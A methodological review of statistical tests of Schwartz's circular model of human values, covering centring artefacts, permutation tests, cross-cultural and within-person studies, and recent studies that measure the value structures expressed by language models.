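Centring can also make groups of vectors look like opposites. Suppose four values concern oneself and four concern other people. The vectors for any two values have a cosine of .8 if the values belong to the same group and .4 if they don't, so all eight vectors point in broadly similar directions. After centring, the cosine is .47 within a group and -.60 between groups.

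The effect is even clearer in a circle. In Browne's function with β₀ = .8 and β₁ = .2, opposite values correlate at .60. Centring removes the constant and leaves the plain cosine, so their correlation becomes -1, as it would if it had started at -.40. A negative figure after centring means that two values are less alike than the average pair. It does not establish that people who care about one care less about the other in absolute terms, or that two directions in a language model pointed away from each other before the subtraction.

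Acton and Revelle recommend the step in every test for a circle, because they wanted to know whether variables are spread out or bunched, and a strong common factor hides this. Garrido and colleagues wanted to interpret the similarities themselves. They advise leaving the step out in most cases, partly because it can change which pairs are the most similar, especially when some conditions vary much more than others.

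Survey researchers also disagree about the correction. *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* left it out, citing evidence that it lowers the internal consistency of value scores and does not reliably correct for how people use the scale.

The raw table is the most important evidence for a claim that values conflict. If opposite values have negative entries there, centring did not create the opposition. If the entries are negative only after centring, they should be compared with -.14, the average that eight centred vectors of equal length must have across pairs. Schwartz's predicted opposites should fall well below that average, and below the pairs at 90 degrees.

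### Twenty-eight numbers from eight values

The usual significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations. With 28 independent observations, a correlation of .40 between measured and predicted similarities would have a p-value of about .035. But the 28 similarities are not independent. Each value appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so one badly measured value distorts seven similarities. The similarities also limit one another. If security has a cosine of .9 with both conformity and power, the cosine between conformity and power must be at least .62.

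A permutation test avoids the assumption. In the version known as the Mantel test, the researcher does the following:

1. Compute the correlation between the measured table and the theory matrix.
2. Shuffle the names of the eight values, moving each value's row and column in the measured table together.
3. Compute the correlation again, and repeat for all 40,320 ways of assigning the names or for a large random selection of them.
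4. Take as the p-value the share of assignments that fit at least as well as the real one.

Shuffling the names moves all seven of a value's similarities together, so the shuffled tables contain the same dependencies as the real one. They also have the same mean, so the negative average caused by centring cannot by itself produce a significant result. Schnell et al. (1985) use this kind of test to find out whether birds that live near each other have more similar songs.

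Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie's order test, for which *RANDALL* supplied a computer program in 1997, uses only the order of the similarities. If eight points are evenly spaced on a circle, every pair 45 degrees apart should be more similar than every pair 90 degrees apart, and so on for wider angles, which gives 288 predictions. The *correspondence index* is the share of predictions that hold minus the share that fail. For the workplace questionnaire, 283 held and five failed, so the index was (283 - 5)/288 = .97. The test then shuffles the names, as in the Mantel test, to see how often chance produces an index at least as high.

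The number of values limits what such a test can show. Eight values have 2,520 different circular orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, but six have only 60. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* applied the test to language models' profiles of 1,636 Chinese occupations on six types of vocational interest. The index was .653, and neighbouring types were on average more similar than distant ones. But the p-value was .136, which means about eight of the 60 possible orders fitted at least as well.

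A significant result shows that the predicted order fits better than random orders, but a rival theory may fit too. For example, data that form four plain clusters can pass this test for a circle. Suppose the data follow the four quadrants exactly, with correlations of 1, 0 and -1 and no circular order within each quadrant. Of the 288 predictions, 192 hold, 96 are ties and none fail, so the index is .67. Only 16 of the 2,520 orders do as well, which gives a p-value of .006.

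A stricter test would shuffle the value names only within quadrants. If values differ only by quadrant, self-direction and stimulation are interchangeable, and swapping them should change the fit by no more than noise. But if the circle is right, the swap puts the wrong value next to achievement and the fit gets worse. Two values in each of four quadrants allow only 16 arrangements, so even data that fit the circle perfectly cannot give a p-value below 1/16, or about .06. Much smaller p-values are possible with the refined theory, where 16 of the 19 values each belong to only one quadrant. These form groups of three, three, five and five, which allow 518,400 arrangements.

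## Strict tests of the circle in human data, across countries and within single persons

Until 2004, the case for Schwartz's circle rested mainly on maps that researchers judged by eye. *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis* (Schwartz and Boehnke, 2004) reported the first statistical test, using new data from 10,857 people in 27 countries. An ordinary factor model lets the correlations between factors take whatever size fits best. Schwartz and Boehnke fixed them in advance to match the pattern a circle implies, and compared several versions of that pattern. In two separate sets of 23 samples, the data supported ten distinct values in a modified quasi-circumplex, but not the simple circumplex.

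Steinmetz and colleagues point out that Schwartz and Boehnke pooled the correlation tables of their samples in this test, so averaging could have hidden a country where the circle fails.

### Three more tests, two of them negative

Hinz, Brähler and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating the Circumplex Structure of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ)*, analysed data from a representative sample of 1,896 Germans using multidimensional scaling, factor analysis of the raw scores and factor analysis of centred scores. They then ranked the pairs of values by their distance on Schwartz's circle and compared this ranking with the data. Each method could place the ten values in two dimensions, but the positions differed between methods, and none reproduced the circle.

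Some disagreement between the methods is unsurprising, because a circle needs two factors, and if an analyst keeps only two from raw ratings, the general factor usually takes up one of them. This doesn't explain why scaling and the centred scores also failed. Hinz and colleagues still thought the questionnaire could measure broader dimensions that combine several values.

Perrinjaquet, Furrer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using the older Schwartz Value Survey. In *A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values*, they analysed French and Swiss responses with Schwartz and Boehnke's method and with CIRCUM, Browne's program for fitting his correlation function. Neither method gave much support to the quasi-circumplex. The researchers attributed this mainly to overlap between values, some of which correlated so strongly that the analysis could not separate them.

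Vecchione, Casconi and Barbaranelli (2009), in *Assessing the Circular Structure of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, came to the opposite conclusion. Using data from 9,847 people, they first found that the ten values were distinct. They then constrained the correlations between the values to a circular pattern, and this model fit the data, although the estimated circle differed from Schwartz's in some places.

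The choice of questionnaire doesn't explain these conflicting results, because each of the two questionnaires passed one test and failed another.

### Eight groups of samples

Steinmetz and colleagues tried to settle the matter by collecting as many correlation tables as they could find. Only 42 of the 392 suitable studies had published their table, so they wrote to 230 authors, of whom 60 sent data. After adding the European Social Survey, they had 318 tables from 65 countries, covering 251,239 people.

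The tables were too different to average into one, so the researchers used Ward's method to sort them into eight groups with similar correlations. They then estimated one table for each group and fitted the quasi-circumplex to it with CIRCUM, taking an RMSEA below .06 as acceptable. The fourth column shows the correlation the model estimates between values on opposite sides of the circle, after removing measurement error.

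| Main contents of the group | People | RMSEA | Opposite values | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin European and Latin American students | 18,615 | .046 | -.11 | Closest to the theory |
| German-speaking and Nordic countries, European Social Survey | 86,337 | .057 | -.20 | Close, with two wide gaps |
| Latin European and English-speaking countries | 17,077 | .000 | .04 | Close, with two wide gaps |
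| Nordic students | 11,152 | None | -1.00 | Close, security misplaced |
| European studies outside the Social Survey | 19,399 | .094 | -.03 | Close, security misplaced |
| English-speaking and Latin American countries, mostly older questionnaire | 4,743 | .038 | .62 | All values in one half of the circle |
| Eastern Europe, European Social Survey | 74,136 | .080 | .11 | Two clusters |
| Mixed cultures | 20,220 | .092 | .32 | Two clusters |

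Three groups, which together include about half of the people, pass on both fit and order. In another group, opposing values correlate at .62, the highest of any group. The fit there is good, but the values cluster in one half of the circle. Steinmetz and colleagues suspect that this group's answers reflect a general factor, possibly response style.

Conflict appears strongest among the Nordic students, with a correlation of -1 between opposite values, but CIRCUM could not invert their table, which the usual estimation requires. Centring can cause this problem because it makes the ten scores add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the other nine. If many of these studies centred their ratings, centring may have produced much of the conflict.

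The groups do not match cultures neatly. Eastern European countries make up most of one failing group, but they also supply a quarter of the tables in a group whose arrangement is close to the theory. Most groups were still quite mixed after the sorting, so a group's estimated circle may not describe any particular sample in it.

### Why a map can pass when a model fails

*The circular structure of values*, a study of China, reanalysed six Chinese samples from an earlier meta-analysis. The maps looked as the theory predicts, but five of the six samples fitted the circular model relatively badly. The model fitted well in a new sample of 10,652 college students.

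An ordinal map uses only the ranking of the correlations. If security correlates at .50 with conformity, .45 with benevolence and -.60 with stimulation, the map has to place conformity nearest to security and stimulation furthest away. If the correlation with benevolence were -.50, the ranking would be unchanged and the same map would fit. A circular model also has to reproduce the sizes of the correlations, using one rule that links correlation to angle for all 45 pairs of values.

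The ranking of the correlations also stays the same if they all rise by the same amount. A map can therefore show a perfect circle even when all the values correlate positively, and people who rate everything highly don't distort it. Such people do affect the result of a confirmatory test, unless the model includes a term for their tendency to give high ratings.

Overlap between neighbouring values also affects maps and factor models differently. If power and achievement correlate almost perfectly, they appear close together on a map, which fits the theory. In a factor model, the same overlap can produce impossible correlations above 1, as it did with the European Social Survey. Perrinjaquet and colleagues' main objection is therefore partly to the ten categories. Schwartz could answer that neighbours on a continuum should overlap, but Perrinjaquet and colleagues also found little support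 for the circular order.

Some of the failures recur, which makes them more informative. In two of the three groups that passed, Steinmetz and colleagues found self-direction between hedonism and stimulation, though the three values lay too close together for their order to be certain. Security was out of place in four groups. In the group closest to the theory, tradition and conformity lay at clearly different angles, although Schwartz had proposed that they share one wedge.

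The two wide gaps also recur, one between power and security and the other between universalism and the openness values. Both lie on the border between values with a personal focus and values with a social focus. In the two failing groups, the values split into clusters along that border, with openness and self-enhancement on one side and conservation and self-transcendence on the other. The gaps look like a milder form of the same deviation.

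### From a circle to an ellipse

The circle's second diagonal axis runs from growth values, such as universalism and self-direction, to protection values, such as power and security. If that axis shrinks, the circle flattens into an ellipse, and eventually into a line with personal values at one end and social values at the other.

The eight evenly spaced values from the previous section show what flattening does. Suppose people vary only a fifth as much on the growth–protection axis as on the personal–social one:

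| Pair | Circle | Flattened circle |
|---|---|---|
| Power, security | .71 | .08 |
| Universalism, self-direction | .71 | .08 |
| Self-direction, power | -.71 | -.08 |
| Universalism, security | -.71 | -.08 |
| Universalism, achievement | -.71 | -.80 |
| Self-direction, security | -1 | -1 |

Concern for others still conflicts with personal success, but universalism no longer conflicts with security, and power and security are no longer close. The order of the values around the ellipse is unchanged.

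In *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (2008), Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues, including Schwartz, compared students and teachers from 38 countries. They estimated how far a sample's map could differ from the average map by chance, and found that chance explained some of the differences but not all. The remaining differences followed a pattern, with a stronger contrast between protection and growth in more developed countries.

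*The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (Strack and Dobewall, 2012) reports that more developed countries deviated less from the average structure in Fontaine and colleagues' analysis, with a standardised relation of -.88 between development and deviation. Centred scores for growth and protection correlated between -.7 and -.2 within samples, and the negative correlations were weaker in less developed countries. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz later found correlations between -.7 and -.4 in the European Social Survey. These were also more strongly negative in more developed countries; their relation to development was -.85.

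Strack and Dobewall objected that centring makes such correlations negative automatically. The size of the artefact is easy to work out. Take n equally related items, centre them, and average one set of a items and another of b items. The two averages will correlate at

r = -√( ab / ((n - a)(n - b)) )

Fontaine and colleagues had 55 items, 11 for growth and 15 for protection, which gives a baseline correlation of -.31. Bilsky and colleagues had 21 items, five for growth and seven for protection, which gives -.40. These baselines are rough because real items are not all equally related. Still, the weakest correlations in both studies are about what one would expect if growth and protection did not conflict.

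To avoid this problem, Strack and Dobewall measured the axes from uncentred correlations. They used four rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2002 to 2008, with 98 samples from 33 countries. Their factor model had three dimensions with loadings fixed in advance. On the first, every item had a loading of 1, which captures *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with everything or with nothing. The other two were the personal–social and growth–protection axes. For each sample, the researchers estimated only how much of the variation in answers each dimension explained:

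| Dimension | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | 12% (Belgium, 2006) | 32% (Turkey, 2008) |
| Personal–social | 10% (Turkey, 2008) | 29% (Slovakia, 2008) |
| Growth–protection | 2% (Turkey, 2008) | 22% (Austria, 2002) |

The growth–protection axis explained less than 5% of the variance in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. Across countries, its strength correlated at .76 with an index of development based on income, insecure employment, women in parliament, broadband and research jobs. The strength of the personal–social axis did not depend on development in this way. Strack and Dobewall concluded that the structure of values in the less developed countries is an ellipse or even a single dimension.

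Strack and Dobewall chose the 5% cutoff because an axis that explains less has an eigenvalue below 1. This rule can discard real factors, as it would have done with the German items on power and achievement, and they call the exercise a "game of numbers". They also took the fixed loadings from Europe as a whole, so if Ukrainians associate the items with different values, the model may miss a second dimension in their answers. The trend across 33 countries is more persuasive than the claim that five of them have only one dimension.

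### Is the flattening real?

People with less schooling or less experience of questionnaires may give noisier answers. Fontaine and colleagues suggested that respondents in less developed countries might lack "test wiseness". But such noise should weaken both axes, and only one shrinks. Schooling also does not easily explain the results of Fontaine and colleagues, who sampled students and teachers. Both groups have plenty of experience with tests in any country, and the link with development was stronger among the teachers.

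Response style is a more serious rival explanation. The more acquiescence a sample showed, the weaker its growth–protection axis tended to be (r = -.71). Acquiescence was almost unrelated to the strength of the personal–social axis, so the explanation cannot be only that acquiescence takes up variation that would otherwise belong to the other axes. It could still hide the growth–protection contrast in particular, for example if respondents regard safety and tolerance as equally respectable answers.

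A limit to the rating scale could have a similar effect, because people have little room to differ if nearly everyone in a country rates protection highly. Strack and Dobewall found that a country's average position on the growth–protection axis predicted the strength of that axis even better than development did, with a correlation of .81. Once they accounted for average position, development explained only another 0.6% of the differences between samples, which could be chance. This doesn't separate an artefact from a real effect, because the same result would follow if development changed people's priorities and those priorities changed the structure.

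Others think the structure itself depends on how people live. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that people in less developed, more agricultural economies have to choose between individual growth and security less often. Fischer, Milfont and Gouveia proposed in 2011 that people with few resources see some growth values as a means of protection. They may care about nature, for instance, because pollution makes their family ill. Universalism, which includes care for nature, would then no longer conflict with security.

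Europe is a poor place to test these ideas because many of the countries where people give little weight to growth values also have a communist past and a weak civil society. Correlations between countries cannot show which of these factors matters.

Schwartz accepts that the deviations exist but interprets them differently. In 2008, he, Fontaine and colleagues described the theory as an excellent account of the average structure across samples. In the later European study, he, Bilsky and Janik wrote that the circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". Strack and Dobewall thought "somewhat" was far too mild for correlations this high.

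Whether the circle counts as universal depends on whether the word refers to the order of the values or to the conflicts between them. Schwartz told Steinmetz and colleagues that his theory claims only a circular order, not equal distance from the centre, and an ellipse keeps that order. Schwartz and Cieciuch found the same order on their pooled map of 49 cultural groups, which supports this modest claim. But Schwartz derived the order from conflicts between values, and he also claims that these conflicts are much the same everywhere. The flattening counts against that second claim, because one of the main conflicts can fade while the order stays the same.

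### One person's values

All these tests compare people with one another. Schwartz's explanation, though, concerns a single person who cannot easily pursue achievement and benevolence at the same time. Three invented people show why the first kind of evidence doesn't establish the second. Each rates two opposite values on a scale from 1 to 6, and gives every other value a 2:

| | Achievement | Benevolence |
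|---|---|---|
| Dora | 5 | 4 |
| Emil | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fay | 4 | 5 |

Across the three people, the two values correlate at -1, the strongest opposition possible. Yet all three rate both values far above the rest, which someone who felt a strong conflict between them would not do. Correlations between people do not depend on the average rating of each value, so they show that Dora cares more about achievement than Fay does, but not that either treats the two values as incompatible.

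Now suppose the three answer again every day for a month, and each person's two ratings rise together on energetic days and fall together on tired ones. Achievement and benevolence then correlate at +1 over time within each person, while the monthly averages still correlate at -1 across people.

*Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* separates these possibilities. A value *trait* is how important a value is to someone in general, and a value *state* is how important it is at a given moment. Each has a structure between people and a structure within a person, so there are four structures to test. Most of the evidence for the circle concerns only the structure of traits between people.

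Gollan and Witte also found the circle within individual adults in 2014. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz tested for it in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* (2017), using five samples that included a representative one from Britain, one from the general population of the United States, and students in Britain and Iran. The data came from three questionnaires: the Schwartz Value Survey and the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

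Their method, called *unfolding*, places people and values as points on the same map. The closer a person is to a value, the more important that value should be to them. The program moves the points until the distances match the ratings as well as possible. It doesn't assume that the values form a circle, so they could end up in two clusters or with no clear arrangement.

If the values form a circle, the map restricts the ratings a person can give. Someone who stands next to self-direction must be fairly near stimulation and universalism, and far from security. Someone equally close to two opposite values must stand near the centre, where all the values are about equally far away. No point on the map therefore fits Dora, Emil and Fay, who rate two opposites highly and everything between them low. If many people answered like that, the unfolding would fit badly even if the correlations between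 people looked consistent with a circle.

In all five samples, Borg and colleagues found a circle whose order largely followed the theory, and most individuals fitted it well. This fit is considerably better evidence for conflict between values within a person than a table of correlations is. Borg, Dobewall and Aavik had shown in 2016 that if the unfolding model holds, the familiar map based on correlations between people follows from it, but not the other way round.

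The result has limits. The program has some freedom in fitting each person, because it uses two coordinates to account for all their ratings. It also places the values using the same people whose fit the researchers then judge. Respondents gave all their ratings at one time, so the results concern traits and don't show changes from one moment to the next or what happens when someone acts on a value. Similar wording of the items could also explain why a person rates neighbouring values alike.

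### Which relations are robust

The contrast between personal and social values has the best support. It explained at least 10% of the variation in each of Strack and Dobewall's 98 samples, and the values divided along it even in the two groups where Steinmetz and colleagues rejected the circle. Schwartz's two broad contrasts, openness versus conservation and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence, depend on it because each sets mostly personal values against mostly social ones. Each therefore keeps much of its opposition when the circle flattens into this one dimension, but the difference between the two contrasts disappears because openness becomes hard to tell from self-enhancement.

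The distinction between growth and protection is clear in countries such as Austria and faint in Turkey and Ukraine. Correlations between values that depend on this distinction should vary accordingly, and the one between tradition and universalism does. Steinmetz and colleagues tried to predict each of the 45 correlations from characteristics of the samples and studies, such as region, age and questionnaire. These characteristics explained half of the variation in the correlation between tradition and universalism, more than for any other pair, but only 11% for conformity and hedonism.

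The order of individual values around the circle is less dependable. The position of security varies, self-direction and stimulation sometimes swap places, and tradition does not reliably share a wedge with conformity. Researchers comparing other data with Schwartz's full circle should not count every swap of neighbouring values as a failure, because many human samples would fail the same test.

Opposite values are also less opposed than a drawing of the circle suggests. In the three groups that passed, the estimated correlations between them were -.20, -.11 and .04, so people who cared a lot about one value cared only slightly less than other people, if at all, about its opposite. Steinmetz and colleagues attribute these weak correlations partly to response styles.

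## Tests on what language models say

The correlations behind the circular model of human values come from differences between people, some of whom put achievement above benevolence while others do the reverse. A language model that fills in a questionnaire once gives a single row of numbers, which is not enough to compute correlations. Repeating the questionnaire doesn't help if the model gives the same answers every time.

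Researchers therefore have to create the variation, and each way of doing so answers a different question:

| What varies | What a correlation between two values then describes |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one prompt | Chance variation in one model's answers |
| The persona the model plays | How the model portrays different people |
| The wording or situation in the prompt | How one model's answers shift with context |
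| The model | How the products of different developers differ |

Suppose a model answers first as Anna and then as Ben, and one character values achievement more and benevolence less than the other. Achievement and benevolence will correlate at -1 across the two sets of answers, even if the model has no priorities of its own. Similarly, a novelist who writes both characters well shows knowledge of people but reveals little about their own values.

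Different models aren't independent respondents, although comparing them looks more like a survey of people. Models from one company share much of their training data and methods. If one developer trains its models to be cautious and polite and another trains for neither, caution and politeness will correlate across their models, even if either could be trained without the other.

How much a model's answers vary between repeated runs depends partly on *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. Some models' answers still vary a good deal at temperature 0, even though a model should then always pick the most likely word.

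### Answering as someone else

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues tested whether the values a model expresses in one session correlate with one another as they do in people (*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, 2024). They gave models Schwartz's questionnaire many times under several kinds of prompt, then compared how the models ranked the values, and how the values correlated, with human data.

The model's correlations closely matched people's with a "value anchoring" prompt, in which the model answers as a person who cares especially about one given value. Other prompts produced less human-like correlations.

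A value-anchoring prompt asks a model to answer as someone who holds one value strongly, such as tradition. The model has to infer what else that person cares about, and its training text contains plenty of information on that. The result is good evidence that models can reproduce how human values go together, but much weaker evidence about how a model's own priorities are organised, because the variation came from the prompts.

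### Sorting 140 statements

Later work tried to do without personas. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 language models sort the same 140 moral statements, such as "Rules should apply equally to everyone, regardless of their social status." People placed each statement in one of nine columns according to how far it is worth prioritising as a general moral principle. Every column had a fixed size:

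| Column | -4 | -3 | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

Under these rules, nobody can rate everything highly and each person's scores add up to zero, so the sort has the same effect as centring. The models ranked all 140 statements, and a program divided each ranking into the same nine columns. Each model did this ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 0.7, which gave 240 sorts.

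The approach, known as Q methodology, is a form of factor analysis that correlates people across items rather than items across people, so a factor is a way of sorting that several people share. Zheng and colleagues found three such stances, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). They then worked out an ideal sort for each.

The names describe the content poorly. For example, the top column of the ideal sort for Liberty & Accountability contains mostly statements about caring for others. The bottom column includes the statements that governments should not tightly control information and that people who benefit from unjust systems should be held accountable.

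Each statement has three coordinates, one from each ideal sort. The statement that loyalty to a group should not excuse serious wrongdoing towards outsiders is at (4, 3, 2), because it ranks fairly high in all three sorts. The statement about protecting people from physical harm, even at a personal sacrifice, is at (-2, -4, 3). Statements with similar rankings in each of the three sorts lie close together. Zheng and colleagues call this arrangement the human value geometry.

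For a model, they took its ten sorts at one temperature and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of statements that capture the most variation. A statement's weights in the first three combinations became its coordinates. The researchers then compared the human and model arrangements in two ways:

- φ: rotate the human arrangement until it fits the model's as well as possible, then correlate the coordinates.
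- ρ: list the distances between all 9,730 pairs of statements in each arrangement, then compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

The table shows six of the models at a temperature of 0. The second column is the average correlation between a model's own repeated sorts.

| Model | Repeated sorts | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | .473 | .372 | .105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .599 | .371 | .176 |
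| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .546 | .277 | .032 |
| Qwen3-Max | .803 | .237 | .122 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | .997 | .065 | -.033 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | None | None |

The highest φ and ρ here are also the highest in the study, but both are low. Because φ is calculated after the best possible rotation, even two unrelated arrangements of 140 points in three dimensions would score roughly .1, and several models scored no higher. In five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the sorts varied too little to produce three coordinates.

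These scores are hard to interpret because the human and model coordinates measure different things. A statement's human coordinates show how high each stance ranks it. Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting each statement's average position, so a model's coordinates show only how its runs differ from one another. A statement that a model puts at the top every time has no effect on them. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose sorts correlate at .997, φ therefore describes the tiny variation between sorts and not the model's stable priorities.

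Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average ranking with the human stance it matched best. This comparison does use the stable priorities, but the correlations were also low, with a median of .14 and a maximum of .33.

The wording of the prompt may matter more than either comparison. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at only .10 at a temperature of 0 and .30 at 0.7. These figures are rough because they ran each wording only three times. But if paraphrasing changes a model's ranking this much, comparing that ranking with a human one partly measures the effect of the prompt's wording.

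The three human stances might also differ in another group, because the researchers recruited the 35 participants through personal networks and 31 of them were under 35 years old. Within this group, leaving out any one participant hardly changed the stances, with average correlations of .95 or more between the old and new versions.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the distance comparison within each of Schwartz's four quadrants. Agreement was uneven, and a single model could resemble people in one quadrant and show weak or even negative agreement in another. The statements do not cover the circle well enough to say much more:

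| Values | Statements |
|---|---|
| Universalism (three kinds) | 56 |
| Benevolence (two kinds) | 26 |
| Conformity, tradition, security | 33 |
| Self-direction (two kinds) | 13 |
| Achievement and dominance | 8 |
| Face | 3 |
| Hedonism | 1 |
| Stimulation, control of resources, humility | 0 |

The researchers put self-direction and universalism in the same border group. Of the 69 statements in that group, 56 are about universalism, so any result for openness to change mostly concerns a value from another quadrant. The study tests whether models and people organise moral statements in the same way, but leaves Schwartz's circle largely untested.

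### Models among survey respondents

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. The researchers asked each model 242 of the survey's questions in each of 625 situations, which made roughly 150,000 queries per model. The situations covered every combination of five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy.

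To turn answers into values, the researchers marked each question as counting for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values. They then used hierarchical clustering to sort the human respondents into five groups:

| Group | Share of people | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | High stimulation and self-direction |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | Low on all ten values |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | High power, almost no stimulation |
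| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | High power and self-direction |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | Very high stimulation, power and self-direction |

Zhang and colleagues list 12 closed models, which companies offer only as a service. Nine of them came closest to the rarest group, the Dynamic Challenger, compared with one of ten open models. The closed models were also further from the human average, at a mean distance of about .95, compared with .75 for the open ones and .53 for people. The researchers conclude that models have values of their own, concentrated in a narrow region at the edge of the human range.

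Six of the nine closed models that matched the Dynamic Challenger are GPT models from OpenAI, so the pattern rests on fewer than nine independent cases. The human groups may also partly reflect how people use rating scales. One group scores low on every value, and another scores very high on three values that include both power and self-direction, which Schwartz places far apart. If the researchers didn't centre the scores, differences in people's overall rating levels would produce groups like these. A model might then resemble the Dynamic Challenger partly because it gives strong answers in general.

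Even without these problems, the distances would reflect how important the values are, not how they are organised. A model could have priorities unlike any human group's and still organise its values in a circle, or it could have ordinary priorities without organising its values that way.

One of the study's results is more relevant to how values are organised. When the situation put pressure on the models, their scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while their scores for universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues think this pattern reflects Schwartz's circle, with self-enhancement and openness more changeable than self-transcendence and conservation. The same division separates values with a personal focus from values with a social focus, which is the best-supported contrast in the human data.

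However, some of the scores seem to rest on very few questions. In the experiments with two smaller models, stimulation scores shifted in steps of .125 and power scores in steps of about .165, as one would expect if only a handful of answers determined each score. Such a score fluctuates more than one averaged over dozens of questions.

Two values can be equally changeable and move in opposite directions, so it also matters which values move together. Correlating a model's ten scores across the 625 situations would show this. Questions that count for two values would have to be left out, because they create correlations by themselves.

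### Factors from the models' own words

All these studies start from human theories or human questionnaires. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, instead applied the dictionary-based approach to language models. Their method, ValueLex, had three steps:

1. Prompt more than 30 models to produce words for the values that guide them.
2. Group words with similar meanings.
3. Use factor analysis to find the dimensions behind them.

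Researchers arrived at three dimensions of language models' values: competence, character and integrity. They take this as a sign that models have a structured value system that differs from the human one.

Ye and colleagues (2025) developed a related method, the generative psycho-lexical approach. A language model reads texts that other models have written, picks out statements that reveal a view, and names the values behind them. The researchers remove duplicate values, score the texts on each remaining value, and run a factor analysis on the scores. This produced five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They report that this system meets the usual psychological criteria and captures models' values better than Schwartz's does.

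The comparison with Schwartz is not a very demanding test, because a system derived from models' writing should suit that writing better than one derived from human needs. An assistant has little to write about pleasure and excitement, for instance, so the absence of hedonism from both lists may reflect the job developers train models to do.

When researchers correlate values across models, a factor shows which values rise and fall together from one model to the next. Companies that invest heavily in accuracy may also invest in thoroughness, and larger models may be better at both. This would produce a competence factor even if no model's accuracy depended on its thoroughness. A fairer test would look for the same factors among one developer's models of similar size, or within a single model across many situations. Even then, a correlation wouldn't show that strengthening one value changes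 another, which is what causal graphs of values are meant to test.

### Using a model to label what people write

Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, used a language model to measure people's values from their private messages. Eighteen people contributed 79 chat logs with friends, relatives and colleagues. A program split each log into conversations wherever two hours passed without a message. For each conversation, Google's open model Gemma 3 rated how strongly the person showed each of Schwartz's ten values, from 1 to 5, or marked the value as having no evidence. This gave usable ratings for 5,869 conversations.

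The researchers correlated the ratings across conversations, after removing differences between participants in their overall level:

| Steps apart on the circle | Pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 10 | .26 |
| 2 | 10 | .09 |
| 3 | 10 | .03 |
| 4 | 10 | -.10 |
| 5 (opposites) | 5 | -.17 |

The correlations fall with each step around the circle, as the circular model predicts. Centring doesn't explain the negative correlations, because centring each conversation's ten ratings would give an average of -.11 over all 45 pairs, and the actual average is about .04. The correlations describe differences between the same people's conversations, so they could be evidence about value states within a person, which most studies of the circle don't provide.

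But Gemma rated all ten values in a single answer, and its prompt named Schwartz's theory and defined each value. If it rated someone high on tradition, it might also rate them high on conformity because it has learned that the two go together. Tradition and conformity had the highest correlation of any neighbouring pair (.61), although Gemma found evidence about tradition in only 18% of conversations.

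Koo and colleagues do show that Gemma's ratings partly match people's own judgments. Before seeing any results, participants judged whether they showed more of a certain value in one relationship or in another. When neutral answers were excluded, their judgments agreed with the direction of Gemma's ratings 71% of the time, on questions the researchers had chosen because the ratings differed most. This supports the ratings of individual values but is little evidence about the correlations between them. Rating each value in a separate request, without mentioning the theory, would better test the circular model.

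### Building the circle into a classifier

If the circle describes how values appear in text, a program given the circle should recognise them better. Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this in *Beyond Independent Labels*, using about 74,000 English sentences that people had labelled for the 19 values. They trained a classifier based on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, and placed the values at equal intervals on a circle.

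They first changed the training, adding a penalty that grew with the distance on the circle between a predicted value and the correct one. As a control, they used a circle with the values in random order. Their measure of accuracy, macro-F1, combines missed labels and false alarms and averages the result over the values, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| No circle | .293 |
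| Schwartz's circle | .296 |
| Random circle | .295 |

The differences were no larger than the variation between training runs, so Schwartz's order gave no reliable advantage. Another version, which also gave partial credit to neighbouring values, reduced the score to .165.

Their second method changed only the classifier's output. For each sentence, a program chose the set of labels with the highest total score, adding a small bonus for neighbouring values and subtracting .2 for opposite ones. Suppose the classifier's evidence exceeds the threshold by .5 for dominance and by .1 for concern about justice. Dominance alone scores .5, but both together score .5 + .1 - .2 = .4, so the program drops the justice label. If the evidence for justice exceeded the threshold by .3, the program would keep both labels.

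This changed about 2.5% of the test sentences and lowered the researchers' measure of incoherence, which reflects how errors are distributed around the circle, from .563 to .548. With a random circle or distances based on how often values occurred together in the training data, the measure stayed at about .563. Yeste and Rosso conclude that the true order of the values matters.

But the measure is defined by Schwartz's circle, so a program that enforces another order would not be expected to improve it. Accuracy is a more independent test, and it barely changed. Macro-F1 rose from .293 to .294, a difference that could be chance. The researchers had also chosen the settings so that accuracy would not fall much. In any case, the circle had few chances to help, because only 6% of the test sentences expressed more than one value.

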